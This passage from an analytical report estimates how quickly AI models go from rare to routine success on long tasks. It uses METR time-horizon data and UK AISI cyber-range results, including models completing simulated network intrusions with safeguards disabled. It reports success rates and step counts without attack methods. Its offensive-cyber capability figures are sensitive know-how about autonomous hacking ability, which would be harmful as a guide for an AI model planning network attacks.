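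With only about eight runs per model and task, luck could explain part of this. An agent with a 76% chance of success would succeed in all eight runs 11% of the time, so the Rust result is compatible with a nine-month transition. The result is hardly compatible with the average curve, because an agent with a 40% chance would succeed in all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The task that went from 0% to 100% is hard to explain with any version of the formula, since even the nine-month curve would produce that result at most about once in 100 cases with eight runs per model (all probabilities computed).

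Success rates on the RE-Bench problems also rose quickly as a group. The average curve gives Opus 4.5 a 41% success rate on eight-hour tasks like these, and its actual average was 40%, including the fifth RE-Bench problem, which it always finished. The curve gives Opus 4.6 a 59% success rate, but the model averaged 96% on the four problems in the table (all figures computed).

However, METR singled out these six tasks while investigating why Opus 4.6's horizon fell so much when public tasks were excluded, so it was looking where the model had done unusually well. Progress looks much slower on the private tasks. On those alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 1.35 times Opus 4.5's horizon on the full suite, equivalent to a doubling every five or six months (computed).

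The four RE-Bench results are also not independent, since a general strength in optimisation could explain them all. The pass mark may exaggerate the change too, because an agent whose solutions all score slightly below the experts' average can go from rare to routine success with a modest improvement.

METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, which supports Anthropic's statement that it did not train the model on them. The model may still have been trained on similar problems. If so, the gain would be real, but it would be weak evidence of improvement on tasks that developers don't train for.

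### Tasks of a fixed length over three years

METR's runs also allow a longer comparison, but only of averages. Each point in Nguyen and Fithian's plot of success rates against release dates is a fitted average for tasks of one length, not a result on a single task.

The fitted slope determines how many doublings separate 10% success from 90%, so the plot can't test the shape of the success curve. It still shows how long the transition took, because the fit doesn't use release dates and nothing forces success to rise steadily over time.

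With the common slope of 0.84, the average success rate on tasks of a given length reaches 10% when the horizon is 1/13.7 of that length, and 90% when it is 13.7 times that length. The table below compares these thresholds with METR's published horizons for a few leading models. All crossings are computed, and models not listed may have crossed some thresholds slightly earlier.

| Task length | Horizon for 10% | First listed model past it | Horizon for 90% | First listed model past it |
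|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 second | before GPT-4 | 3.4 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| 1 minute | 4 seconds | before GPT-4 | 14 minutes | o1 (December 2024) |
| 4 minutes | 18 seconds | before GPT-4 | 55 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
| 15 minutes | 1.1 minutes | before GPT-4 | 3.4 hours | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| 1 hour | 4.4 minutes | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14 hours | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
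| 4 hours | 18 minutes | o1 (December 2024) | 55 hours | – |
| 16 hours | 70 minutes | o3 (April 2025) | 219 hours | – |

Only the one-hour tasks went from rare to routine success in this period, which took roughly 37 months. GPT-4 already succeeded at about 9% of them in March 2023. Success reached 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 months later and 90% with Mythos Preview 14 months after that. If the horizon grew steadily, the logistic curve would make the two halves equally long, so the second half was shorter because the horizon has grown faster since 2024.

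The last date depends on METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. Using a common slope shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%. Shortening a 16-hour horizon by the same proportion would give Mythos Preview an 88% success rate on one-hour tasks (computed). The earlier dates are less certain because the different fits disagree most about models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while they nearly agree about the strongest models.

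The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a cruder series, in which models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and later more than 40%. If the second figure describes models from the end of 2025, the log-odds rose by at least 0.11 a month, and a full transition would take at most about 42 months (computed). METR's common curve gives about 80% for one-hour tasks at the end of 2025 (computed). AISI's tasks may therefore be harder than METR's tasks of the same length, but the two rates of change are compatible.

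### A 20-hour cyber exercise

AISI has also given many models the same long task, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. A model has to complete its 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model. The intervals below are calculated, and so are the predictions, which apply METR's average curve to a 20-hour task.

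| Model | Date | Runs | Average steps | Completed runs | 95% interval | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | about 11 | 0 | 0–52% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0–31% | 39% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 10 | 22 | 3 | 7–65% | at least 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10 | – | 3 | 7–65% | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 10 | – | 6 | 26–88% | – |

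The exercise was harder for Opus 4.6 than an average task of its length. With a 39% chance of success per run, the model would have failed all ten runs less than 1% of the time (computed). The transition therefore started later than the exercise's length suggests.

Success on the task rose quickly once it began. The newer version of Mythos Preview came about three months after Opus 4.6, and the average trend would raise the log-odds of success by 0.45 in that time. With a gain of that size, the chance of seeing no successes in ten runs of Opus 4.6 and at least six in ten runs of the newer Mythos Preview is at most about 1 in 200, whatever Opus 4.6's true success rate. That maximum rises to about 1 in 110 for a 20-month transition and about 1 in 20 for a nine-month transition (all computed).

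The changes from one model to the next are much less certain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, ten runs of each would still show a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, up to about one time in eight (computed). Reports also differ on GPT-5.5's result. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave two successes in ten, and AISI's May post gave three.

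Later tests show no clear progress after May. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covered a July assessment in which the strongest models succeeded six or seven times out of ten, which is not yet routine success. Progress may still have continued. On a nine-month transition, a 60% success rate would rise to about 80% in two months, and ten runs can't reliably distinguish the two (computed).

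### What the average number of steps adds

The average number of steps is more informative than ten pass-or-fail results because it also measures progress in failed runs. If every step carries the same risk of ending the run, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a 4.7% risk per step, and the first Mythos Preview's 22 steps imply 2.4%. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps in the July assessment, which implies 0.7%. These percentages are computed from the averages.

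For success on a 32-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, the risk of failure at each step has to fall from 6.9% to 0.33%, which is 4.4 halvings. The risk halved 2.7 times in the five to five and a half months between Opus 4.6 and the July assessment. At that pace, the whole transition would take eight or nine months (computed). This is close to the nine months implied by Zhao's repeated runs, even though the tasks and the method are different.

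The equal-risk assumption predicts higher success rates than the models achieved. Under it, Opus 4.6 would succeed in 22% of runs, the first Mythos Preview in 46%, and the leading models in July in 80% (computed). The actual rates were 0%, 30%, and 60% to 70%. Each gap could be chance, but all three are in the same direction, so the later steps are probably harder than the early ones. Finishing the exercise would then take longer than the average number of steps suggests.

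The pace also reflects an unusually strong group of models, and would have looked slower if the transition had begun with a weaker group. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, no faster than METR's software trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that rate, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

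AISI's other results from the same spring were similar. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On security puzzles that AISI rates as expert-level, no model had succeeded before April 2025, and the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. At the usual log-odds increase of 0.15 a month, the success rate would have had to start at 31% to reach 73% in a year (computed). This average over several tasks therefore also rose faster than METR's curve predicts.

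### From no successes to success in every completed run

The largest jump came on Zero Energy, a later and harder range that, unlike The Last Ones, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. One more GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

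These results can test the formula even without a human time for the task, because a task's length affects when the transition happens but not how fast. GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times in a row, so its true success rate was probably at least 76%. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the log-odds of success had risen at the average rate over those three months, Sol would have had at least a 67% chance of success and would have failed even three attempts in a row only about 4% of the time. All three percentages were computed for this report.

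AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. However, a setup error made the exercise easier than AISI intended by giving the models more access at the start. This makes the successes less impressive, but it can't explain the difference from Sol if all three models started with the same access.

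Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no people were defending the network. Attacking a real company's network would be a different task, and the transition from rare to routine success could come later.

Both newer models already have a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, so that rate can't rise further, but the time and cost of a run can still fall. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

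### Why single tasks seem to move faster

Transitions appear to take a few months in the records of single tasks, but about three years in the fitted averages for one-hour tasks. Averages would show slower transitions if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The table below gives transition times computed from the clearest results, assuming that log-odds (or, for The Last Ones, the risk per step) kept changing at the observed pace.

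| Record | What it measures | Observed change | Implied transition time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scaling law, METR | One task | 25% to 86% in 2.4 months | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, AISI | One task | 16 to 28.5 steps in about 5 months | 8 or 9 months |
| Hour-long tasks, METR | Fitted average | 9% to about 90% in 37 months | 37 months |
| Hour-long tasks, AISI | Average | under 5% to over 40% in about 2 years | at most 42 months |

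The gap is probably overstated, because the way people choose and publish these records favours fast transitions. METR listed its six tasks while investigating an unusual result. AISI designs ranges to be difficult for current models, and a first success is more newsworthy than another failure. A task whose success rate rises from 10% to 30% over a year is less likely to get its own report. The transition for a typical single task could therefore take much longer than four to nine months, and the 20-month estimate remains plausible.

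A jump between two models could also be a quirk of the newer one, which its successors might not share. The Last Ones provides some evidence against this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from different companies and first completed the exercise in the same month, and four publicly available closed models had completed it by July. The exercise therefore seems to be similarly difficult for different models. The evidence from Zero Energy is weaker, because both successful models are from the same OpenAI family. Results from a third model would be needed to show whether the gains on METR's six tasks lasted.

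Success on a long task may also go from rare to routine quickly because one difficult part can block everything after it. Until a model gets past that part, its success rate stays near zero, however much it improves elsewhere. Once it does, the rate may rise sharply. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower fit this description, as the model got stuck in a part of the range unrelated to the industrial systems the exercise was meant to test.

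The same kind of obstacle can make progress on a task appear to stall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* followed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, through ten runs of The Last Ones. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

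Kimi K3, another downloadable model, came out a month later and did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found it well behind the leading models. It reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten, according to The Decoder. In July, downloadable models were therefore still near the beginning of the transition from rare to routine success on this exercise, while the best closed models were past the middle.

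Neither Opus model succeeded at METR's "which does worse" task in eight runs each, making it the clearest case of no visible progress. These failures don't show how far away success is. Even if the true success rate had risen from almost zero to 20%, Opus 4.6 would still have had about a one in six chance of failing all eight runs (computed).
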